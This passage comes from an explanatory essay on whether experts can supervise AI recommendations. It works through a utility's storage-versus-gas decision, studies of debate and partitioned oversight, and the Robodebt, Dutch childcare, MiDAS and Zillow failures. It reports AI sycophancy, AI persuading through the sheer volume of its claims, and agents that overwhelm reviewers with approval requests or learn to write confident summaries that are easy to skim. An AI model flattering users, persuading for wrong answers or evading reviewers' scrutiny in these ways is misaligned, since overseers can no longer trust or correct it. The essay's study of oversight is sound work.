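If the engine is right 95% of the time and the engineer is right 80% of the time, their combined accuracy is 99%, assuming that the cases the engine gets wrong are no harder for her than the rest. The less discerning engineer described earlier reduced the same system's accuracy to 88%.

### What the utility could verify

An engine's recommendation combines many claims, and some are much easier to check than others.

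| Claim | How a reviewer could check it | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Storage will cost $112m a year | Recalculate it from suppliers' quotes and borrowing costs | Whether the batteries will last as long as promised |
| The batteries can cover the evening peak | Run last winter's hourly demand through the design | Whether future peaks will last longer |
| Demand will grow by 2% a year for fifteen years | Check the arithmetic and the recent trend | Whether the forecast is right |
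| Storage is the best option | Compare it with full calculations for the others | Whether the engine left out a better one |

The financier can check the cost figure in a few days, much faster than she could plan the project herself. An explanation that lists the quotes and shows the calculation is therefore useful even if the engine arrived at the figure some other way. Fok and Weld also think that, for single decisions, it matters more that people can verify an explanation than that it is faithful.

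The financier can find a mistake in the engine's reasoning, but no explanation lets her confirm a forecast of demand in fifteen years. The engine might cite electric cars, new factories and population growth, which are all sensible reasons, but an equally sensible explanation could support a forecast of 1% or 3%.

To check the claim that storage is the best option, an expert also needs to see how the alternatives compare. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the AI has to say which is nearest. They expect that showing the shortest path to one exit wouldn't help people much, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would. Most explanations justify only the recommended option, so the utility should ask for equally detailed calculations for gas, storage and waiting.

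High stakes give reviewers a reason to check, but not always the ability. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. Using the earlier notation, where *d* is the share of errors a reviewer catches and *M* is the cost of acting on a bad recommendation, a check is worth paying for if it costs less than

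(1 − *a*)*dM*

If the engine is wrong 5% of the time, a bad choice costs $200m and a check catches half of the errors, the utility should be willing to spend up to $5m on the check. This ignores any good advice the reviewer wrongly rejects. If nobody can test a claim, *d*, the share of errors a check catches, is close to zero, and reviewers gain little by studying the explanation longer, however much is at stake.

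Experts may not want to spend their time this way either. Airline pilots told Zhang that having to question each recommendation would burden them more than it would help. Zhang suggests that AI should support the steps before a decision and offer a recommendation only towards the end. The utility's financier could then ask the engine for particular figures as she builds her own comparison, and check each one as she uses it.

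### Understanding or tested reliability

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be identical to the model and nobody would need the original. If the explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and users don't know which those are.

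Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. A few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as the proprietary score used in *Loomis*. Readable models can also reveal faults that ordinary accuracy tests miss. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model of pneumonia deaths in which asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. Asthma patients in the data had survived more often because hospitals treated them more intensively. Doctors could see the asthma rule and remove it, whereas a test on the same hospitals' records would have counted it as accurate.

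The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in another 2019 article. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they had evidence that it was effective. Many treatments with convincing explanations have also turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that hospitals should demand proof that a system is accurate in the setting where they will use it, and that insisting on understanding how the system works could lead to deaths.

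Experiments offer little support for Rudin's position on individual decisions. Fok and Weld report that people did not decide significantly better with readable models than with explanations of opaque ones. London's position therefore seems stronger for a task that hospitals perform thousands of times, provided the tests can catch errors like the one about asthma.

Rudin's argument is stronger than London's for one-off strategic decisions, because London's depends on trials that a board can't run. A drug company can give a medicine to thousands of patients and compare them with a control group, but the utility makes too few large investments to test the engine that way. Without evidence that the engine is reliable, the board needs reasons for each recommendation that it can examine.

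Rudin's solution doesn't fully work here either, because a readable model also needs past cases to learn from, and a short list of rules can't take in draft regulations and supply contracts as a language model can. But the utility could have the engine build an ordinary spreadsheet that calculates the cost of each option from a few stated assumptions. Reviewers could read it, correct it and change the assumptions, and the board could base its decision on the spreadsheet rather than on the engine's account of its reasoning.

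Supporters of deferring can object that human experts don't give faithful explanations either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings but said they chose it for its quality. The engineer's reasons for preferring gas could be just as unreliable, so there is good reason to make her put her assumptions in the same spreadsheet, but that doesn't make the engine's assumptions any easier to test.

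Any forecast of demand fifteen years from now is a guess, so the board should also ask whether the utility could add or cancel batteries later if the forecast is wrong.

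## Whether domain experts can supervise a system more capable than they are

An explanation helps an expert only with the claims she can test, and a strategic recommendation contains many she can't. Some are outside her field, while others are within it but depend on judgement, and the system's judgement may be better than hers. Reviewers from other fields can fill the gaps in her knowledge, but they are no help if the system outperforms all of them.

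### What falls between the reviewers

Each of the utility's reviewers can verify part of the case for storage and has to trust the rest.

| Reviewer | What she can verify | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The batteries can cover the evening peak and keep the grid stable | Prices, borrowing costs and contract terms |
| Financier | The costs and income add up | How quickly the batteries wear out |
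| Lawyer | The permits and supply contracts are valid | How the utility will actually run the batteries |

Suppose the engine's plan depends on running the batteries twice a day, once to cover the evening peak and once to sell cheap overnight power at breakfast. The engineer confirms that the batteries can do this. The financier confirms that the trading income makes storage cheaper than gas, and the lawyer confirms that the manufacturer guarantees the batteries for fifteen years. But the guarantee allows only one full cycle a day. All three checked their own part correctly, yet the recommendation is wrong. They could discover the error in a meeting, but only if someone thought to ask how often the batteries would run.

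None of the reviewers checks the engine's objective or the options it dropped, and none specialises in the faults typical of AI systems, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which sycophantic models sided with users more often than people judging the same situations did. Users still preferred and trusted these models more than less flattering ones. If the engineer asked mostly about batteries while setting up the engine, it may recommend batteries partly for that reason, and she will read the result as independent support for her view.

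These gaps reduce the share of errors that a review can catch. Suppose reviewers overrule half of the errors that lie within a single field and none of the others. If only 40% of the engine's errors lie within a single field, reviewers catch 20% of all errors instead of 50%. If they also reject 10% of its good advice, the ratio of the error catch rate to the rate of wrongly rejected advice falls from 5 to 2. By the earlier test, the review then stops improving accuracy once the engine is right 67% of the time, rather than 83%.

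The utility can narrow the gaps fairly cheaply by making one person responsible for every assumption that appears in more than one part of the file, and by adding a reviewer who knows how language models fail.

### When a recommendation surprises the expert

In 2016 the AI system AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at the board game Go. In the second game it played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. In the fourth game it played several moves that looked like mistakes and were, and it lost. In both games, the rest of play showed within hours whether the moves were good. If the engine recommends something that looks wrong to the engineer, the utility may have to wait ten years to find out whether it is.

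A domain expert's surprise at a good system's recommendation is only weak evidence that the recommendation is wrong, because the system will usually be right when they disagree. She therefore has to rely on the argument for the recommendation, and a capable system can argue well for a wrong answer.

### Why a convincing case is weak evidence

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 written conversations. In most of them, paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human.

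The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems still shifted opinions further, by 4.6 or 6.0 points depending on how the researchers pooled their studies.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. They coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Separately, they held the AI to roughly the debaters' typing speed and message length.

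| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, so its advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with those limits and about 37 without them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

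An expert who asks herself whether the engine's case is convincing may therefore be responding to how many points it makes rather than whether they are true. The utility's reviewers know the subject better than the participants did, have weeks instead of minutes, and can look things up. But knowledge helped only modestly in the study, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, and a utility does much the same when it asks its engine to make the case for a recommendation.

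The board could give each option two pages, which would limit the effect of volume but push some of the evidence into annexes. Waiting would also help, though few boards can wait long enough. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Letting two systems argue

AI safety researchers have worked for about a decade on scalable oversight, the search for methods that let weaker supervisors judge the work of a more capable system. One of the best-known methods is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue opposite sides of a question, replying to each other for a fixed number of rounds, and a human judge then decides which side is right. Developers can also train the systems by rewarding the winner.

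The method rests on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. At the utility, one system might argue for storage and claim that the batteries will last fifteen years. The other might reply that the manufacturer tested them at 20°C, while the site reaches 40°C in summer. The engineer can check the test temperature even though she couldn't have redone the whole analysis.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who heard from a single AI adviser,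 which argued for either the true or the false statement, did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

Judges who had read a debate still chose the false statement more than four times in ten, compared with the five in ten expected from random guessing. A weighted vote among several judges was right 65.3% of the time. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the judges had not seen debated, but the increase from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

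Debate was less dependable with AI judges weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. An organisation therefore can't assume that a cheaper model can do the judging.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when debate helps, using five pairings of strong debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. One system proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or object. Debate helped in three pairings, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic's opinion to read.

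A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests a low-effort routine for the utility. It could ask a second system for its strongest objection to storage and have the engineer test that objection, instead of having her compare two long essays.

### Ruling out answers one field at a time

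Debate is meant to help a judge who is less able than the system, while partitioned supervision is meant for problems that span more fields than any one expert knows. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the fact that specialists who can't solve a problem can often tell that the answer lies outside their field. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart.

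One method estimates how often a system is right, even if nobody knows all the right answers. Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in her field. She usually says no, which rules out one answer. Among the questions where the specialist said no, the organisers calculate *q*, the share on which the system avoided the ruled-out answer.

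A system that is right always avoids the ruled-out answer. A system that is wrong picks it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong answers. If *A* is the system's accuracy, then

1 − *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), so *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If there are four possible answers and the system avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Ruling out one answer gives less information than identifying the correct one, so the organisers would need about 3.9 times as many of these judgments for an equally precise estimate.

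On a large set of medical abstracts, this method estimated a language model's accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary answers. It did much worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, where it estimated 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary answers. But no doctors or analysts took part. Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' responses from the known answers, so the simulated specialists never made the mistakes that real ones would.

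The utility's board couldn't use the method to decide whether to build storage. The method measures a system's record over many questions, and each question needs one right answer that belongs to a single field. Building storage is an engineering, financial and legal choice. If none of the three reviewers rules it out, they have shown that it is feasible but not that it is better than gas. The utility could use the method to test how well its engine explains power cuts, by asking the people responsible for the lines, the substations and the control software whether their part was at fault.

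### Research that confirms the first answer

Reviewers usually know what the system recommended before they start checking, which exposes them to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what they already believe. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple oversight methods under this condition. They told participants that a language model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right 75% of the time.

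In the first study, 192 people answered two-option questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than the model itself. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were about as accurate as the others overall, but more accurate when the model was wrong.

The second study was closer to a real review. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. After researching a question, the freelancers were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. About half of them also had a list of points to check, written by the model, but it didn't help. Both groups got 73% or 74% of the questions right, while ten people who did the same research without any AI got 73%.

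The research helped somewhat, since the freelancers moved further towards the model's answer when it was right. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims. Similarly, the utility's financier could verify ten true statements in the engine's file and become more confident in an eleventh that she never checked.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. They think the participants succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

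### From test questions to strategy

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed a way to score the judges. Elasky and colleagues warn against assuming that their results hold where answers are hard to verify. Answers to strategic questions are hard to verify, and debate would face several problems there.

Two systems debating gas and storage may both be defending a reasonable choice, because the better option depends on how the board values cost and emissions. They may also disagree about demand in fifteen years, which the judge cannot check. If the utility assigns one system to each option, neither has a reason to mention the factory scheme.

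Debate may still help with one part of the decision, reviewing long documents. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge hadn't seen. A reviewer with thousands of pages to read is in a similar position to that judge. A critic that has read every page could point her to the few checkable claims on which the recommendation depends.

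Even debate may become less reliable as the systems improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others that tested oversight in four games, including debate. In every game, supervisors succeeded less often as the gap in capability between them and the supervised system grew. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case in which a leading AI company has used such a method in its regular work. A utility that relied on debate for a major investment would therefore be using a method that the companies building these systems are not known to use regularly themselves.

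### More output than anyone can read

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI systems will produce more than human reviewers can check long before the content becomes too difficult for experts. They quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says staff now have little choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read another's work.

Mitchell and colleagues make a similar argument about AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human involvement. An agent produces plans, messages and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Because they mostly watch, they lose track of what the agent is doing and are poorly prepared to step in when something goes wrong. If developers treat these hasty approvals as signs of success, they may train the agent to write confident summaries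 that are easy to skim.

This is less of a problem for a single recommendation that a board has weeks to consider. It matters more once the utility lets the engine act. The engine might submit a site survey for the financier's approval, then a deposit, then a grid connection, each too small to need the board's attention. By the fortieth approval, the utility could be committed to storage even though nobody had decided on it.

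Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations require approval only for steps that need human judgement, and group related steps so that a reviewer can assess them together. They also recommend testing reviewers with planted errors, comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions, and rotating reviewers. Nobody should review work they stand to benefit from. They admit that tracking how closely people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully.

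Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position but don't test these proposals together. Much of their evidence about agents comes from programmers, who approve far more steps in a day than a board does in a year. Critics could reply that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that an agent acts, whereas a search engine returns pages for the user to judge.

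Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding check for AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, work on it would stop until someone could. The utility could hold a similar session before the board votes. Its three reviewers might discover the problem with the battery guarantee if they had to explain the whole plan together. But people can understand a recommendation thoroughly and still not notice that it is wrong.

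### Supervising without matching the system

Optimists reply that people often supervise others who are better at the job. The trustees of a pension fund can't pick shares as well as the manager they hire, but they can examine her record, compare her with other managers and limit how much she may invest in one company. On this view, a utility could supervise its engine in the same three ways without being able to judge each recommendation.

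A good record takes many cases to establish. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The utility would need about 60 faultless cases to rule out an error rate above 5%, and it will never build 60 power stations. It could test the engine on other utilities' past decisions, but a language model's training data may include the outcomes of those decisions.

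Comparing systems works well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time on a choice between two options. If their errors are unrelated, they will be right about 99% of the time when they agree. If they share half of their errors, this falls to about 94%, and the board will get fewer warnings because the systems will disagree less often. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, adding more AI judges to a panel did not significantly improve its accuracy.

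These tests also need people who understand how AI systems fail, so an organisation that relies on the tests can't leave supervision to domain experts alone.

Limiting what the engine may commit requires the least knowledge of the system. The utility could order a quarter of the batteries, run them through a winter and pay for an option to buy the rest at a fixed price. If the batteries wore out too quickly or the evening peak lasted longer than expected, it might find out before spending most of the money. The utility can't test a large gas plant this way, so the limit favours whatever it can buy in stages, even when the gas plant would have been the better choice.

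## What happened when institutions deferred to automated systems

Experiments on supervision leave out the superiors, budgets and deadlines that experts work under. The best evidence of their effects comes from organisations that relied on an automated system until it failed badly enough to prompt an investigation. Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used such systems to look for people who had received public money they weren't entitled to. The American property company Zillow used one to decide what to pay for houses.

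### Robodebt: a warning before the first letter

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings. It had records of what people declared each fortnight, and the tax office had records of what employers paid them over a year. A mismatch between the two used to be only a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the people involved and, if necessary, asked their employers for details.

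The scheme known as Robodebt removed most of this work. According to a royal commission overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department asked people to explain a mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't explain it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result. It could also add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she claimed. Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so she owes nothing.

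Specialists at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, raised legal concerns when the department asked them about the proposed scheme in late 2014. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes a policy official who replied that the method "does not accord with legislation". He couldn't see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in court. A departmental lawyer advised in December that such debts might not be consistent with the law.

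In February 2015 two ministers received a briefing that said the law would have to change. One of them, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should work on this. But later that month Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told colleagues at Social Services that the scheme would not use averaging, although he knew it would. The proposal that reached the cabinet's spending committee in March didn't mention averaging and said no new law was needed. It was one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio, and the ministers worked mainly from summaries.

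The anti-corruption commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the lawyers at Human Services about an early draft, although the draft's checklist recorded that the legal risk had been assessed.

Withnell told investigators he was exhausted and under relentless pressure from his superior, and other witnesses said staff were afraid to bring her bad news. Some staff also had a reason to think the scheme was lawful, because compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort after a full investigation. The scheme's designers didn't see that skipping the investigation made a difference.

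The two inquiries disagree about how much of this was dishonest. The royal commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped or had become lawful. The anti-corruption commission accepted that some staff may honestly have thought the law allowed averaging. It found that Withnell and one other official had acted corruptly, and cleared four people, including Morrison. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that neither official was referred to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

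### How Robodebt survived its critics

The designers wanted as little human involvement as possible, so they left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to be the usual result rather than a last resort. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

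In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. By Christmas the press had covered many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and there were reports of a young man's suicide. The scheme continued for almost three more years, even though several bodies had the power to question it.

In early 2017, a lawyer at Social Services wrote new advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. The royal commission found that pressure on the lawyer had influenced the advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked that year whether the scheme was legal. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services and the second official found to have acted corruptly, intentionally misled him. His April report found the scheme's rules consistent with the law, and ministers then cited the report as proof.

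Members of an appeals tribunal set aside some debts because averaging couldn't prove them. Human Services corrected those cases and continued with the rest. The tribunal didn't publish such decisions, so other people with the same problem couldn't use them. In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised. Lawyers Weekly reported that its former principal legal officer described a "very siloed" culture to the royal commission.

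Two people with Robodebt debts went to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on it alone. It repaid A$746m to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751bn. Running and winding up the scheme cost about A$971m, according to a minister quoting the royal commission in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7bn over five years.

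Lawyers and policy staff had found the error, but they could only advise against the scheme and had no power to stop it. Their advice also had to pass through managers who wanted the scheme approved. In *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Macdonald (2023) describes other public servants who raised concerns and felt silenced, including some who left the public service.

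The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that cabinet proposals include any legal advice about the need for new legislation, so that a manager can't leave it out. The government had adopted that rule by February 2026. The commission also wanted agencies to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions for independent experts to examine, and proposed a body to audit them.

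### Dutch parents accused of fraud

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance for childcare. From 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they made mistakes on a form or paid too little of their share of the cost, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It also treated dual nationality as a ground for suspicion. Parents lost the allowance without learning why.

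Software selected some of these families. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International describes a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for review. Nationality was one factor in the score. The staff made the decision, but the system didn't show them why it had given a family a high score, and they had no practical way to test it.

The model was only part of the cause. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents for using the same childminding agency. When they found a small error, they often reclaimed a full year's allowance because they believed the law required it. With a more accurate model, officials would have investigated fewer innocent families, but that penalty would still have been unfair.

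A specialist objected in this case too. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. By then the parents' lawyer, several journalists and two members of parliament had spent years trying to find out what had happened.

The Dutch government resigned a month after a committee of the House of Representatives published *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), its report on the child benefits scandal. Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that at least 10,000 people were labelled fraudsters, and some lost their jobs, marriages or homes. The government promised each family at least €30,000. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports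 that hundreds of children were taken from their parents.

According to that article, a second inquiry into how the affair could have happened found that agencies had become harsher towards innocent mistakes just as budget cuts and digitisation left people with less help to avoid them.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It decided who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had obtained them by fraud, according to FOX 17 (2016). People flagged for fraud could have to repay the money plus a penalty of four times the amount.

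A federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), after claimants accused of fraud sued officials and contractors. At that stage of the case, the court had to assume that the claimants' account was true. If MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire, and it could treat a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. It also sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period, much as Robodebt did.

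In a state review of cases that MiDAS had decided without staff, 93% of the fraud findings were wrong (Michigan Public, 2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives figures for about 28,000 further cases from 2013 to 2015. The agency had reversed about 47.5% of those it reviewed in 2017. Staff had generally played some part in these cases, so human involvement may have prevented many errors. But the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and with nearly half of the reviewed findings reversed, staff involvement was not an adequate safeguard.

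Claimants' lawyers and local journalists did much to expose the errors. In autumn 2015, two years after MiDAS started, the agency said its employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In April 2016, state auditors still told the agency to explain its accusations better.

The agency also had little financial reason to look for mistakes. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3m in 2011 to about $155m in 2016, and the state legislature took $10m from it to help balance the budget. Anyone looking only at the accounts could have mistaken thousands of false accusations for a successful campaign against fraud.

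### Zillow's house prices

Zillow Offers bought houses, repaired them and resold them. The company used software to predict each house's resale price, and it told shareholders in a letter quoted by WRAL TechWire that it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. It planned to come within 2% of breaking even on each house.

ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* (2021) reports that the business's result swung by about 12 percentage points in half a year, to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the last quarter of 2021. Zillow must have been making about 5% to 7% in the spring, which was also well outside its plan. Its forecasts were wrong then too, but the error was easy to mistake for success because it made money.

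The error was expensive because Zillow owned so many houses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8bn, an average of $400,000 each. At that price, a loss of 5% to 7% is $20,000 to $28,000 a house, when the plan allowed for $8,000. Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304m in the third quarter and expected to lose another $240m to $265m in the fourth.

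When Zillow paused its home purchases, it first blamed a shortage of workers. Two weeks later it closed the home-buying business and admitted that it couldn't predict prices well enough, according to Fortune (2021). It still owned 9,800 houses and planned to cut a quarter of its workforce of about 8,000.

The evidence about Zillow's pricing staff is weaker than the evidence about its losses. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that managers had raised the software's offers to win more sellers and had stopped pricing staff from changing the figures. Shareholders who sued made similar allegations. If these accounts are right, Zillow had experts who could override the system and took that power away while its offers were too high. Both the software's forecasts and the managers' desire to grow would then have contributed to the losses.

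### Who paid for the errors

Zillow acted much faster than the three governments, largely because it was losing its own money.

| System | Who bore the cost of an error | What forced a change | Time until the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Welfare recipients | Court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice | About four years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents | Journalists, members of parliament and an inquiry | About eight years |
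| MiDAS | Unemployed people | Lawsuits and press reports | About two years |
| Zillow Offers | Zillow and its shareholders | The company's own accounts | A few months |

Zillow also had good feedback on outcomes, since reselling a house showed within months whether it had paid too much. The owner of a power station has to wait for results, but the agencies could have gotten similar feedback before sending any letters by checking a random sample of debts against payslips. Their accounts didn't reveal every error, because a wrong debt that somebody paid without complaint looked the same as a correct one.

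The utility in the earlier example resembles the agencies more than it resembles Zillow. Its customers suffer the blackout if the engine underestimates demand, and pay for the unused plant through their bills if it overestimates. The directors who approved the plan may have left by then. A regulator could get the utility to notice its mistakes sooner by making shareholders pay part of the cost.

### Albania's AI minister and other recent cases

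The systems in these four cases are at least five years old. In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced a newer one, an AI "minister" called Diella that would oversee public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports. The president's decree kept a human accountable by making Rama responsible for Diella.

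*Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) describes a speech in which Diella's avatar defended its appointment by saying that the constitution doesn't mention "flesh or blood". At the time, The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* noted that it was unclear how much human oversight there would be. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports a lawsuit by the actor Anila Bisha, who says she never agreed to lend the minister her face and voice.

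No contract that Diella awarded, or bid that it rejected, appears to be on the public record. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) still describes its procurement role as something the prime minister has said it would do. We therefore cannot say whether Diella decides anything, ranks bids for officials or mainly serves as a symbol.

Corruption would still be possible even if nobody could bribe Diella. An official could write a tender so that only one company meets its conditions, and Diella could then apply those conditions perfectly. Outsiders could judge whether Diella had reduced corruption only if Albania published the criteria, Diella's assessments and any changes officials made.

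The result was clearer at Krafton, the games company that lost in court after following ChatGPT's advice. As in Robodebt, managers had advice from specialists but preferred a more convenient answer. A language model makes such answers easier to get, because a manager can keep rewording the question until it gives one.

### What the cases can show about AI

Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". The failures of such software are little evidence of how well a modern system would judge a strategic question. Supporters of deferring to AI can add that a capable system, asked to read the Social Security Act, might well have given the same warning as the lawyers.

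But the Australian government already had that warning. Managers kept the lawyers' advice out of the cabinet paper, and they could have kept an engine's advice out too. Better judgement would have helped in this case only if it had reached someone with the authority and willingness to act on it.

None of the three governments deferred to software on the strategic decision either. People decided to automate, and the systems then made thousands of small decisions under that policy. The utility's board would be handing over a strategic decision itself. The cases are more useful as evidence of how an organisation behaves once it depends on a system. Australia's government included Robodebt's savings in its budget before it had properly tested the scheme, and each official who defended the scheme made it harder for the next one to admit the error.

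These cases also suggest that the presence of experts isn't enough to make their supervision a safeguard. The Australian lawyers and Palmen noticed the problem and said so, but other people could ignore them, so automation bias doesn't explain what happened to them. A utility that wants its engineer's review to protect it would have to let her send her objection directly to the board, in her own words, and delay the vote until the directors had answered it.

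### The cases nobody investigates

Parliaments and courts investigate disasters, but rarely a tax office whose software finds real errors for ten years, so a collection of famous failures can't show how often automation fails. Such a collection also leaves out some failures. The royal commission had no doubt that some people repaid money they didn't owe because they couldn't prove they didn't owe it. If every victim of a scheme did the same, the scheme might never come to light.

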